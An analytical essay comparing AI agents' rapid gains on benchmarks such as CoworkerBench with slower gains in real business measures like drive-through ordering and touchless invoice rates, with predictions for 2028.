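In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations have to change before they can benefit. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has similarly argued that computers pay off when companies also invest in changes such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures. Cabot Bank, for example, saved more on exceptions by reorganising its clerks than by installing new technology.

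Accounts payable is another example. Much of the manual work is in steps that employers haven't automated. Few US finance chiefs use AI agents in daily operations, and better models won't reduce the manual work at companies that haven't installed them.

The table compares progress on tests with progress in working businesses. The last column shows the yearly growth in successes per failure, to allow comparison between success rates that started at different levels. The touchless rate counts an invoice as a success if nobody handled it.

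| Measure | Period | Success rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoworkerBench* workdays | April–November 2026 | 20% to 68% | 39 times |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | March–October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 6 times |
| *τ-Knowledge* banking tasks | March–December 2026 | 25.5% to 51.3% | 4.5 times |
| Drive-through orders finished by the software | Summer 2025 to summer 2026 | 77% to 84% | 1.5 times |
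| Touchless invoices | 2024–2026 | 32.6% to 38.3% | 1.1 times |

METR's doubling time and GPT-5's curve imply growth of about 6.6 times a year on software tasks of a fixed length. The three measures that use the newest models have grown at roughly that rate or faster, although *CoworkerBench* exaggerates the gain because its designers kept only hard tasks. The two measures from ordinary businesses have grown much more slowly, as the organisational view predicts, but the drive-through samples are small and the touchless rate also depends on how many purchases have an order.

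Slow organisations can't be the whole explanation for the gap, because agents also fail often at OpenAI, where researchers have little reason to be slow adopters. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In answer to a hypothetical survey question reported by EconoTimes, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. Yet the agents failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received, which suggests that agents can be extremely valuable while still failing often.

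Better models may also shorten the organisational delay. Cabot had to retrain its staff, and the hospital in Wornow and colleagues' study had to keep repairing its bot. An agent that can read a changed screen and ask a clerk what to do needs less preparation. Taco Bell added voice ordering at almost 400 restaurants in under a year, which is fast for a change in how restaurants work.

### What to look for by 2028

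If AI improves as quickly at ordinary business tasks as it has on METR's software tasks, failures should soon become rare. Drive-through software that finished 84% of orders in summer 2026 would finish about 99.5% two years later. If it kept improving at the pace of the past year, it would finish about 92%, and restaurants would still need someone on the headset. Intouch should be able to distinguish the two outcomes from its annual visits, even with fewer than a hundred orders.

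At its recent pace, the touchless rate for invoices would reach only about 44% in 2028. A much larger increase would be evidence against the view that organisations determine how fast automation advances, especially if the share of invoices with a purchase order did not also rise. If the rate barely changes while models get nearly everything right on tests like *APEX-Accounting*, then model capability was not what limited it.

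Patel's original argument implies that an agent without continual learning should make about as many mistakes on a company's unwritten rules in its sixth month as in its first, unless somebody writes the rules down for it. A company could check this by counting how often a clerk has to correct the same error twice. If agents' scores on the hidden-fact questions from *Era* rose with no change in how the agents learn, that would suggest they can infer from existing records some of what employees pick up at work.

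The most informative test would be to repeat AccountingBench, in which models closed a real company's books month after month. If getting better at longer tasks is enough, a 2028 model should finish a year with balances close to the accountant's. If the obstacle is learning on the job, its errors should still build up, mostly in entries that depend on how that particular company does things. If the obstacle is reliability, most runs should go well and a few should go badly wrong, with no sign beforehand of which ones will fail. And if the limit is how quickly organisations change, the model could pass the test easily while most companies still had people closing their books.
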